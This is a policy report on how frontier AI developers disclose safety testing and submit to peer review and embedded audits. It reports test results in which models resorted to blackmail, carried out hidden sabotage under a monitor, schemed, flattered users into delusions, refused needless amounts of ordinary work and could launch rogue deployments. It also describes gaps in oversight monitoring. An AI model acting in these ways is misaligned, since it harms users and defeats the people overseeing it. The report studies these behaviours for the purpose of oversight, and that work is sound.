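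The Future of Life Institute's index reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain danger levels. Putting the pledges in writing did not stop the companies from retreating, but it meant critics could point to the change.

The best evidence that a standard form draws out information comes from the transparency index, which also shows that the effect can fade. Its researchers first searched for public information themselves, then in 2024 asked companies to fill in a report. The average score rose from 37 to 58, and companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. In 2025 the average fell to 41, partly because the researchers changed the indicators and made several harder to meet, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). But some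 companies also disclosed less. AI21 Labs, for example, reported its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle, and Wan and colleagues suspect that big companies want to avoid a very low rank but see little reward for a high one.

These scores measure disclosure and stated policy, and only slightly how safe a company's models are. IBM's score of 95 means that it documents its models thoroughly, but they could still be more or less dangerous than Anthropic's. Stelling and colleagues warn that a company's practice may differ from its written commitments. The Future of Life Institute's index includes some safety benchmark results and a record of incidents, but it also gives credit for answering its survey and for endorsing a 2025 statement on superintelligence. Mistral, Alibaba, xAI and DeepSeek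 didn't answer the survey. Mistral, which lets users download and modify its models, told the news agency AFP that the index doesn't suit how it develops them, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Anthropic comes first in two of the rankings, but they don't independently confirm each other, because both assess safety frameworks under the same four headings.

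### Objections

A detailed report could help a competitor or someone trying to build a weapon. Kolt and colleagues would withhold training methods from competitors altogether. *STREAM (ChemBio)* lets a developer leave out sensitive details without losing marks if it shows them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publishes that body's confirmation. The public then has to trust that body, but this is better than having only the company's word.

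Reporting also takes time, and safety teams often work to tight commercial deadlines. STREAM's drafters wrote sample answers and found that many criteria needed only a few sentences, since a developer that has run a test properly already knows details such as how many questions it contained. This argument is weaker for expensive items such as a human baseline, although the standard accepts cost as a reason for not having one.

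Kolt and colleagues warn that a company obliged to disclose its test results may decide to test less. STREAM can't prevent this, because it grades only the tests a company chose to run and report. Kolt and colleagues suggest legal protection for companies that report in good faith. A law could also require the tests themselves, as the EU does for the most capable models.

Another worry is that companies will learn to fill in the form well without becoming any safer. STREAM tries to make this harder by replacing vague prompts with specific ones, such as whether anyone independently reviewed the answer key. It acknowledges that a report can meet the standard even if the test it describes is badly flawed. Supporters answer that a full description lets experts find the flaw. That is true of flaws visible in the description, such as an answer format that is too easy, but it doesn't protect against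 a company that makes things up.

### Should reporting be compulsory?

The best argument for keeping reporting voluntary is that nobody yet knows how to do it well. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, notes that nuclear regulators can quantify risk because they study a limited set of accidents, those that damage the reactor core. AI developers face a much vaguer range of dangers, many from systems that don't exist yet, and could need decades to develop mature methods. He wants companies to manage risk the way they build products, by releasing a rough version early, finding its flaws and revising it. He thinks critics should worry less about missing rigour and more about whether companies revise their frameworks often and settle the questions they have left open.

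Some evidence already supports his concern about fixing practice too early. Charnock and colleagues recommend that developers report their internal models' scores on two public benchmarks, but note in the same paper that the best models may soon score too high for the benchmarks to be informative. A law that named these benchmarks could leave companies reporting useless numbers for years.

But companies can also weaken their commitments, as four have done with their pledges to pause. Stelling and colleagues point out that outsiders struggle to tell sensible adaptation from retreat unless a company publishes a log of its changes and the reasons for them. A voluntary scheme also misses the companies that don't volunteer, and it penalises those that do, because only the developers that report their problems are embarrassed by them. Kolt and colleagues suggest that developers pay a deposit and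 get it back in stages as they report in good faith, though the least cooperative companies would presumably not pay it. Wan and colleagues don't expect market forces to improve disclosure in many of the areas where it is poorest, and think governments should consider stepping in.

A law can make reporting compulsory and leave the details to a standard that experts update. STREAM describes itself as "version 1" and expects to be revised. California's rules on safety frameworks are similarly flexible, but they let a company lawfully lower its own threshold. If the law also required developers to report dangerous-capability tests to a common standard, a company could still choose its threshold, but it would have to publish the score and the expert baseline so others could judge whether that threshold was reasonable.

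## The case for review by peers

A detailed report is useful only if some of its readers can tell a good test from a bad one. An easy answer format hid o3's progress in virology until SecureBio retested the model, and supporters of peer review argue that regulators and journalists will miss most weaknesses of this kind. The people who know how tests go wrong are the ones who build them, and they mostly work for developers or a few specialist evaluators.

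Peers also bring tests that the developer never thought of. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) argues that no single team can explore all the ways to vary a scenario meant to tempt a model into misbehaving. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) makes a similar point about independent evaluators, who bring specialised knowledge as well as new ideas.

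Rivals have another reason to review each other's models carefully. Developers train their models in similar ways, so a flaw in one company's model may well be present in another's, and a disaster at one company would lead to public anger and new laws that affect the rest. US nuclear operators reasoned in much the same way when they began inspecting each other's plants after the accident at Three Mile Island.

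What peers can find depends on what they receive. A rival developer may get access to the model and run its own tests. An invited expert may get the developer's written argument that the model is safe and some of the evidence for it. Referees for a scientific journal get a manuscript and can delay publication until its authors answer their questions.

### Rivals testing each other's models

In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its internal safety tests on the other's models, and both published their results on 27 August. Anthropic tested OpenAI's general-purpose models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and its reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, which work through a problem at length before they answer. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company also reported its own models' results for comparison.

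All six models were already public, and the testers reached them through an API, the interface that outside programmers use. Each company relaxed some of the external safety filters that would have blocked the test requests, but left in place the refusals its models had learned in training. The results therefore describe the models themselves. Bowman and colleagues warn that many of the results will not carry over to ChatGPT, which can have extra instructions and filters.

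In its largest test, Anthropic had a version of Claude Opus 4 without the usual refusals play the user. The misuse scores come from about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and another 250 of 80 turns. Claude Opus 4 also scored the conversations, in nearly all cases without being told which model it was scoring. In other tests, Anthropic placed the models in fictional situations where they could resort to blackmail, or asked them to carry out a harmful side task while another AI system monitored them for it.

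OpenAI (2025) tested whether the Claude models would keep following an operator's instructions when a user pushed against them, and whether they would resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. It also measured how often the models made up facts. To test for scheming, such as breaking a promise or lying about unfinished work, it used 13 scenarios designed with the evaluator Apollo Research and ran each one 100 times.

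| Tester | Subject | Main result | Caveat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Help with harmful requests | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often gave detailed help with drugs, bombs and planning attacks. Claude Opus 4 resisted more, and o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 were the most cautious | The operator's instructions encouraged the models to comply |
| Anthropic | Needless refusals | About 4% of conversations for o3, under 1% for Claude Sonnet 4 | The scenarios were extreme |
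| Anthropic | Blackmail | 9% of runs for o3, 1% for o4-mini | Anthropic had to alter the scenario for these two, so the figures aren't comparable with those for other models |
| Anthropic | Hidden sabotage | Claude models succeeded more often than OpenAI's | Most of the gap came from a set-up that discarded the models' reasoning between turns |
| OpenAI | Following the operator over the user | Both Claude models and o3 scored 100% at guarding a password. The Claude models did slightly better than o3 when instructions conflicted | For the conflict test, OpenAI reused prompts that its staff had found by attacking particular models |
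| OpenAI | Jailbreaks | Claude models did somewhat worse than o3 and o4-mini | Grading errors explained most of the gap on one of the two tests |
| OpenAI | Made-up facts | Claude models refused up to 70% of questions. o3 and o4-mini answered far more, and got more right and more wrong | The models could not search the web |
| OpenAI | Scheming | o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates. Claude Opus 4 with reasoning switched on and o4-mini did worse | Testers had built nearly all the scenarios to catch OpenAI's smaller reasoning models |

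Bowman and colleagues found no model "egregiously misaligned", and judged that o3 behaved as well as Anthropic's own models or better. They saw sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user, in every model, though least in o3. In the worst cases, a model first advised a user with apparent delusions to seek help, then began to encourage the delusions after a few more messages. This was most common in Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1.

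Both companies published findings that favoured their competitor. Anthropic ranked o3 alongside or above its own models, which makes its criticism of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 easier to believe. OpenAI's staff read many of Claude's apparent failures on a jailbreak test and concluded that errors by the automatic grader explained most of the difference in scores. In one case, a landlord wanted a polite excuse for turning away families and disabled people. Claude Opus 4 offered lawful criteria for screening tenants, and the grader marked this as a failure. OpenAI could have published the lower score without comment, and few readers would have known that the grader was at fault.

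The exercise gives weaker support to the idea that peers find what the developer has missed. OpenAI wrote that Anthropic's findings generally matched problems it was already working on, but credited Anthropic with some scenarios outside OpenAI's usual range, such as tests of whether a model would report wrongdoing to the press. Anthropic said testing a rival's models had also shown it how to improve its own tests.

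Skill at testing models doesn't always transfer to a competitor's model. Anthropic used a text-only set-up built for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors in using tools in about 6% of all transcripts. Anthropic left out o3-pro, OpenAI's flagship reasoning model, because it was incompatible with Anthropic's tools. Anthropic also could not run tests that depend on reading a model's private reasoning, whereas OpenAI could quote Claude's reasoning in its report. If a rival fails to get dangerous behaviour out of a model, the cause may be inexperience with that model.

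For these reasons, both companies warned against making exact comparisons and against using the results to estimate how often the models misbehave in ordinary use. Bowman and colleagues say the blackmail scenarios are best used to prove that a behaviour can occur. A peer can settle a capability claim of this kind with one clear example. The exercise could not show that the models were safe, and it did not address whether either company follows its own safety rules.

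#### The second round that did not appear

On 21 September 2026, the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were close to another agreement. According to Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other’s AI models*, a legally binding contract would give each company API access to the other's commercial models, and neither would keep data from the tests.

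Accounts of what happened next differ. Mint describes talks still in progress, as does *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026). *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) says the companies reached the contract stage and then abandoned the deal for unknown reasons. This is weak evidence, because Ehsan was writing for an investment site and relied on a podcast's summary. However, the original headline, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*, fits Ehsan's version slightly better. Neither company appears to have published a second round of results by early December 2026.

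Ehsan suggests why a company's lawyers might object. A tester learns where a rival's model fails, which the rival would normally treat as a trade secret. The tester also collects the model's answers, which it could use to train a cheaper imitation, a practice called distillation. Banning the tester from keeping data would reduce that risk, but it might also leave the tester without the transcripts it needs to defend a disputed finding.

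Liability is another obstacle. Elon Musk, who has proposed a similar scheme, said that a company would face "enormous" liability if it released a model after a rival had raised a red flag. This gives the public good reason to want the tests, because a company would find the warning hard to ignore, but it also discourages companies from volunteering. Ehsan therefore concludes that cross-testing will probably have to be compulsory. Bowman and colleagues had predicted in 2025 that closely coordinated exercises would remain a small part of Anthropic's safety testing because they take so much organising. They thought it would be easier for developers to publish their test materials for others to use.

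### Experts reviewing a written argument

More tests do not help much if the developer draws the wrong conclusion from them. Anthropic has therefore asked METR, a non-profit evaluator, to review its reasoning. METR's first review, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), examined the company's argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage. METR (2026) did the same for Claude Opus 4.6. In both cases, Anthropic let METR see an unredacted version of its risk report.

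The third review, published in May 2026, is the most instructive. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 argued that Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's less capable models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. The fear is that a model able to do researchers' jobs could speed up work on AI or weapons faster than anyone could control. Opus 4.6 scored too high on most of Anthropic's tests of independent work for those tests to rule out the danger, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff.

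The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* points out that this answer covers anything from zero to nearly 50%. The survey results would have been the same whether all 16 respondents thought the chance was 40% or one in a thousand.

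Five of the 16 participants did not choose that answer at first. Anthropic contacted them individually and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR found that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. In fact, 15 participants put the chance below 50%, some of them after a follow-up conversation, and one gave no direct answer.

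METR also criticised the wording. Staff read in the title and opening line that their answers would help decide whether a stricter safety level applied, and the table containing the main question referred to abilities "we don't expect to see". Only people whose answers implied a higher risk got a follow-up message, which might have encouraged them to back down. METR already doubted, because of its own trials with programmers, that people can accurately judge how much AI affects their work.

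The argument also had gaps that better survey results would not have filled. Anthropic treated AI research as an early warning for other fields, assuming that a model would automate AI research before, say, biology. METR thought this was probably right but wanted evidence. It also noted that progress could speed up dangerously without full automation, if models ran all the experiments and people only chose the direction.

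METR concluded that the report's evidence was inadequate and that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic on that evidence alone. It still accepted that the risk was very low, mainly because of its own tests of Opus 4.6 and because, after months of public use, there was no credible report that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. Anthropic had also sent METR examples of the model's mistakes and some internal monitoring results, which helped but were not enough.

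This example shows what a document review can do. METR found the missing step in the argument and the flaw in the survey's answers through careful reading and knowledge of the subject. A lay reader might have found "none of the participants" reassuring. METR also suggested remedies, such as an option for a chance below 1%, a larger sample and neutral wording. It prepared a second version of its review, expecting Anthropic to correct the account of the missing answer.

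But METR knew about that missing answer because Anthropic had told it. It saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations. It had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed the five employees hard, but it could not rule this out. If the company had chosen not to mention a second, less favourable survey, a review of this kind could not have revealed it. Where the report did not provide enough evidence, METR used evidence from outside the document to reach its verdict. Much less of that evidence would have been available for a model still in private use.

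The timing also limited what the review could achieve. METR began on 6 March, after Opus 4.6 was released, and sent Anthropic its finished reviews on 27 April. By then Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, and neither the report's argument nor METR's verdict applied to it.

### Review before journal publication

*STREAM (ChemBio)* observes that developers often present their safety tests like scientific papers but leave out basic details of method. A journal's reviewers can insist on those details. The best-known case of such review is R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. Eight referees examined DeepSeek's paper about the model before *Nature* published it that September.

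According to the journal's editorial on the paper, the referees asked whether R1 had done well on some tests because the questions were in its training data. DeepSeek described how it had tried to remove such questions, and added results from tests published after the model's release. The referees also objected that the paper contained too little about safety, including how easily someone might build an unsafe model from R1. DeepSeek added a section describing its safety tests and comparing R1 with rival models. It also gave more technical detail and toned down language that made the model sound human.

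DeepSeek had put R1's weights online, so the referees and anyone else could run the model and check many of its scores. They could not check everything about its training. Some people suspected that DeepSeek had trained R1 on the output of OpenAI's models. DeepSeek denied doing so deliberately, but acknowledged that the web text used in earlier training might include some written by AI. Without the full training data, the referees had to take much of this on trust. Other researchers got similar results with the published method, which made the denial more plausible but could not prove it.

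Journal review improved the public record of a model that people had been using for eight months, but it could not have delayed the release. A company that keeps its weights private would give referees much less to examine.

### Joint testing by national institutes

Government institutes have some of the same expertise and no competing product. In late 2024 the US and UK AI safety institutes tested OpenAI's o1 before its release and gave the company their findings, according to NIST, the US standards agency that housed the American institute. The two teams ran separate but complementary tests, which covered more than one team could have. But because the tests were different, a difference in scores would not show that either team had made a mistake.

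Agreement between teams is stronger evidence when they try to measure the same thing. In November 2024, institutes from the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore led a trial exercise on Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with published weights. It tested the model's general knowledge, its tendency to make up answers and its performance in several languages. The institutes reported that small differences in method and in how testers had tuned the model could affect the results.

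If a peer repeats a developer's test and gets a different score, the two may have used different prompts or allowed the model a different number of attempts, so the developer's report was not necessarily false. To find out, they would need to compare their procedures in detail, which is one reason peer review depends on the full reporting that STREAM calls for. Joint exercises also help peers agree on procedures before anyone has a stake in the result.

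### What the company under review controls

Peers can only examine what they are given. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested public models, and an agreement they discussed in 2026 would have covered only commercial ones. Neither would cover a model used only internally, which could be more capable and have fewer safeguards. OpenAI has since agreed to give four outside evaluators access to unreleased models and internal records, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, but none of the four is a rival developer.

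Competitors have the right skills to review a model, but a developer is unlikely to offer them that much access. The records that would best explain the model's behaviour, such as its training data and training methods, are also the ones a competitor could most easily copy.

Competition law also constrains peer review. The United States and the European Union both restrict agreements between rivals that reduce competition, and an exchange of commercially sensitive information can count as part of such an agreement. Testing a released model through an API reveals little that a paying customer could not learn, but testing an unreleased one could reveal what a competitor is about to launch and when. An agreement to delay a model until a rival was satisfied would be legally riskier still, because two competitors would be agreeing to hold back a product, even if their reason was safety.

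The issue has become more pressing now that OpenAI is working with its main competitors on safety measures, as reported in Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). Companies could reduce the legal risk by having an independent body run the tests and share only the safety findings, or by acting under a law that requires the exchange. Ehsan raises a different concern, that if two dominant companies certify each other, this could do little for safety while making it harder for smaller companies to enter the market.

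Rivals may also go easy on each other because each knows that its own models will be reviewed next. OpenAI and Anthropic also exchanged results before publication to avoid misunderstandings. Their reports contain enough criticism to suggest that they did not abuse this arrangement in 2025. But the stakes were fairly low, since the models had been public for some time and OpenAI could answer several of the criticisms by pointing to its newly launched GPT-5. A finding that would stop the other company from releasing a major model would be a harder test of candour.

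An independent reviewer such as METR avoids the problem of commercial rivalry but still depends on the company's cooperation. According to NPR, outside evaluators face an imbalance of power and possible conflicts of interest. METR's 2026 review covered the report's section on automated research but not those on chemical and biological weapons, where METR says it lacks expertise. A nondisclosure agreement allowed Anthropic to remove sensitive material and, while the process was a pilot, to veto publication. Anthropic did neither, and METR wants future agreements to allow only redactions.

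A company can also decide not to seek a review. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, had the authority to request an outside review of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. The commentator thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not done so when the report came out.

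## The case for auditors with inside access

OpenAI reported in 2026 that its monitoring missed less than 0.1% of the traffic from AI agents working inside the company. But the monitoring did not cover the security tests in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face that July, so it raised no alarm. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) gives this example. The percentage could have been correct for the activity it described, even though it left out the activity that mattered. A rival testing OpenAI's models through an API could not have discovered the gap, and an expert reading a risk report would have had little reason to suspect one. Someone with access to the monitoring system could have checked which activity the figure left out.

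Much of the danger from a model depends on how its developer uses it: which tasks it gets, what it can access, who monitors it and how quickly anyone responds to a warning. Some AI agents inside a company may be able to access model weights or start training runs. The company changes these arrangements constantly, so any replica it builds for outside testers can soon be out of date, and the testers would struggle to tell whether it was ever accurate.

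A finished model also may not show what happened during its training. In one stage of training OpenAI's o3, the rate at which the model wrote about being tested rose from 2% to over 20%. Charnock and colleagues warn that a troubling tendency can appear midway through training and leave no visible trace in the released model.

Brundage and colleagues argue that publishing more would not solve the problem, because some of the detail should stay confidential and much of it takes an expert to interpret. They want independent auditors to read the confidential material and judge the whole company, including its computer security and how it makes safety decisions, since a reviewer who examines only one model may wrongly conclude that the company has its risks under control. Some of the coauthors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, evaluators that would gain work if audits became normal,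 but they also know better than most how little access evaluators usually get.

Two trials in 2026 support the argument. In March, one METR employee spent three weeks inside Anthropic testing part of the system that monitors the company's own agents, and found several weaknesses that Anthropic had not known about. METR described one as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Anthropic fixed another within 24 hours. Between 21 July and 11 August, METR and the non-profit Redwood Research ran a similar exercise at OpenAI and found new weaknesses, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI said it had since patched all the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

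### Four levels of assurance

An auditor with "inside access" might have three weeks with one team or a permanent desk, and readers need to know which. Brundage and colleagues propose indicating this with four levels of audit, called AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

An AAL-1 audit takes a few weeks, matches the best current practice and supports conclusions mainly about the one system it examines. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for every frontier developer and want the companies closest to the state of the art to reach AAL-2 soon. An AAL-2 auditor sees more confidential information, takes less on trust and assesses risk across the company, but would still probably miss a well-organised deception.

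At AAL-3 and AAL-4, the auditor examines all systems, procedures and risks, and takes less for granted at each level. An auditor could rule out deception serious enough to matter only at AAL-4. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues judged that neither level was yet technically or organisationally feasible, so no auditor can currently guarantee that a determined company has hidden nothing.

The access an auditor needs grows with the level of the audit. It can include the model's internals, details of its training, records of how the company allocates computing power, minutes of decisions, and interviews. If the company thinks some material is too sensitive to share widely, a few members of the audit team could read it on site under a strict nondisclosure agreement. An AI system could instead summarise it for them, but they would then have to trust the summary.

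An audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks because companies keep changing their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and the finding to lapse automatically when those conditions change. They would combine occasional deep reviews of matters that change slowly, such as governance, with automated checks on things that change daily, and add extra reviews after a new release or serious incident.

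### Seven questions to settle first

Charnock and colleagues describe in more detail how evaluators would work inside a company. They list seven questions that the evaluators and the company should settle in advance, and recommend an answer to each. The paper focuses on risks from a developer's use of its own models.

| Question | Options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What do evaluators examine? | Monitoring of internal agents; limits on what the agents can do and reach; alignment (whether models behave as their developers intend) | All three, as a minimum |
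| Where do they get evidence? | Live systems, staff, documents | All three, with the same access as employees who do similar work. The company explains any refusal |
| How long do they stay? | A fixed period, until they finish, or permanently | Permanently |
| When do they investigate? | When the company asks, on a schedule, after particular events, or unannounced | Continuously, with targeted investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
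| What terms apply? | Rules on access, security, independence and legal protection | Agree on all four before starting |
| What do they publish? | Nothing, a notice that the review took place, a summary, or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
| Who hears about serious problems? | Nobody in particular, a senior employee, the board, or a government body | A named senior employee, then the board or another oversight body |

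An evaluator can check the three sources of evidence against each other. Suppose an incident log lists every alert as reviewed. The evaluator can trigger a test alert to see what happens, and ask the people on duty how much time they normally spend on each alert. Staff also know about unwritten practices, but they may choose their words carefully around an evaluator or move a sensitive conversation to a channel the evaluator can't see.

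A fixed period is easy to plan, but the evaluators may run out of time just as they find something. METR and Redwood expected to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in but spent six. Evaluators who stay permanently can follow up whatever they find and check that repairs last. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear plant, and a federal regulator has a continuous presence inside American banks with assets above $500 billion. But after years in the same office, evaluators may grow too close to the people they assess. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators who work elsewhere should periodically review their findings.

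A company that chooses when to invite evaluators may invite them when it expects good results. Surprise visits, which inspectors of nuclear material and food factories make, would give it less chance to prepare. Such visits are harder to arrange at an AI company, where an evaluator may need vetting, a company laptop and an escort.

Under the recommended publication rules, a company could remove sensitive details from a report but could not remove a finding for being unfavourable. The evaluators would say whether the redactions affected their conclusions. The company would then publish a plan for carrying out the recommendations it accepted and its reasons for rejecting any others.

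METR's public account of its March trial at Anthropic describes no formal procedure for cases where the company declines to fix a serious problem. Charnock and colleagues propose letting evaluators take such problems to the board, or to a body such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. They would eventually add a government body as a last resort, but they expect this to be difficult while assessments are voluntary. They leave open how serious a problem must be before evaluators escalate it.

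### Laws, promises and an accord

Charnock and colleagues list Illinois's SB 315 among existing regulatory requirements. The clause they quote requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with one section of the law, which includes a requirement to publish a safety framework. The audit therefore concerns the company's conduct, and a company that has written itself an undemanding framework should find it easier to pass. The EU's Code of Practice also calls for qualified outside evaluators, but their job is to test models.

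As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 would have let the state designate private bodies to certify developers that volunteered, and AB 1405 would have set up a public register of AI auditors. In those versions, neither bill would have required a frontier developer to undergo an audit.

At the federal level, six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). According to The Decoder, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in June for compulsory testing by qualified third parties for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. He also wanted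 a government agency to be able to block or withdraw dangerous models, much as the Federal Aviation Administration can with aircraft.

The same month, OpenAI proposed compulsory federal evaluations of the most capable models before release, but argued that regulators should not decide whether a company may release them, according to CSO Online (2026). Under that proposal, a company could still release a model after a bad result. Both proposals focus on the period before release, which may be too late for a model the company already uses in its own work.

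On 12 September, Amodei wrote that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to host outside evaluators with ongoing access. They would have desks in its offices, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of its internal risk-assessment teams. Anthropic could redact material that was security-sensitive, commercially sensitive, legally privileged or confidential to a third party, but it could not remove a finding for being unfavourable. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then promised independent evaluators "employee-like access".

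### What OpenAI agreed to in November

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced its agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. The terms below come from the organisations' announcements, as quoted or described by thezvi, ITPro and Mother Jones.

| Evaluator | Task and length | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether its safeguards would notice. Six people for four months | Selected models, including unreleased ones, with training data and monitoring records. OpenAI selects the staff Apollo may talk to and can withhold material for security, technical or intellectual-property reasons | Two reports. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential material |
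| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. A second assessment, of monitoring, depends on further agreement | Versions of the model saved during that run, with samples of its behaviour and monitoring records | Findings, after redaction |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 | Selected models, tests, results and researchers approved by OpenAI | No results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
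| Goodfire | Analysis of models' inner workings during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Lessons and findings as the work proceeds |

Apollo's assignment is the closest to an audit because OpenAI has made specific claims for it to check: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo will also say which questions it could not assess. METR sets its own priorities within the training run it is studying.

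Apollo may publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions. Readers would at least know that some information was missing, though they might not know what it was.

Critics compared these terms with Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that the evaluators had narrow assignments, that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and that none can read Slack, the messaging system where staff discuss their work. If an employee not on Apollo's approved list contacts its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Mother Jones,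 whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, adds that in many cases OpenAI also approves the individual members of the evaluators' teams. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assignment was narrower than METR had proposed.

thezvi welcomes the programme and the choice of evaluators but makes a more serious criticism, that none of the four assignments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Such conduct claims are the ones for which an auditor most needs to be inside the company. What the evaluators will mainly examine is how OpenAI's models behave and whether its tests and safeguards would catch misbehaviour.

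OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said evaluators could ask to speak to staff not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving evaluators access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models. These are reasonable points about a first attempt, but they don't show that the access is like an employee's. OpenAI's announcement linked the programme to the White House Accord, which it described as an agreement to independent assessments of its safety controls, a lower standard than the one Altman had set.

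Anthropic's promise was more detailed than OpenAI's, and keeping it would require a large change from its earlier practice. In March, Anthropic hosted one METR employee for a single exercise, with only tentative plans for a follow-up. A permanent team with the same permissions as internal risk staff would see far more.

#### The dismissals

In October 2026, a month before the agreements, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. All three had been closely involved in the outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and one, Tomek Korbak, had been the evaluators' technical contact at the company. According to thezvi, the stated reason was some form of inappropriate information-sharing during an outside safety collaboration.

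The researchers put more emphasis on how OpenAI handled its promise. Mikita Balesni wrote that the week he left, outside auditors were still negotiating with OpenAI over small improvements to their access. He asked colleagues why these negotiations were necessary after Altman's public commitment, and "nobody had a good answer". Korbak called the promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. After the November announcement, the three researchers said the arrangements made it easy for OpenAI to hide things.

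Public evidence does not show whether the dismissals were justified. If the researchers broke a legitimate confidentiality rule, OpenAI had a reason to dismiss them unrelated to weakening outside scrutiny. Either way, employees who deal with evaluators have seen colleagues lose their jobs over sharing information and may say less, which would make staff interviews less useful.

### Money, size and the right to publish

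An evaluator that depends on a company for income has a reason to soften its conclusions. The AI Evaluator Forum's minimum conditions for embedded evaluators rule out significant commercial ties and payments that depend on the findings. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships and work under standard terms, so that companies can't look for a lenient auditor. They also call for urgent work on payment methods that would make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. A separate body would accredit the auditors and could withdraw accreditation, much as a US board oversees the accountants who audit listed companies.

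Money is a more obvious issue for some evaluators than for others. Goodfire's work is primarily for OpenAI's own researchers, and thezvi thinks it looks much like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. METR says on its website that companies including OpenAI and Anthropic have provided it with model access and tokens, the units in which companies measure and sell model use.

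Even without a fee, an evaluator needs the company to invite it back. METR is unusually frank about this in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and answered detailed questions about how they used and monitored them. Any company could leave without public notice at any point before it approved the use of its confidential information, so readers cannot know whether a fifth company started and then withdrew. METR says it offered this option partly because it needed good working relationships. It also challenged relatively few redactions, left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and tried not to invite the comparisons between companies that supporters of standard reports want.

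The four companies had no right to approve METR's final report. METR found that the companies' internal AI agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. It also found that the agents could not have made these deployments hard to stop.

Evaluators have not gained this freedom everywhere. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol that June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published account. After the summer exercise on OpenAI's monitoring, the company received a 61-page report and the public a broad summary. CNA reports that METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. Apollo's right to explain the effect of redactions is an improvement, but it applies to one contract.

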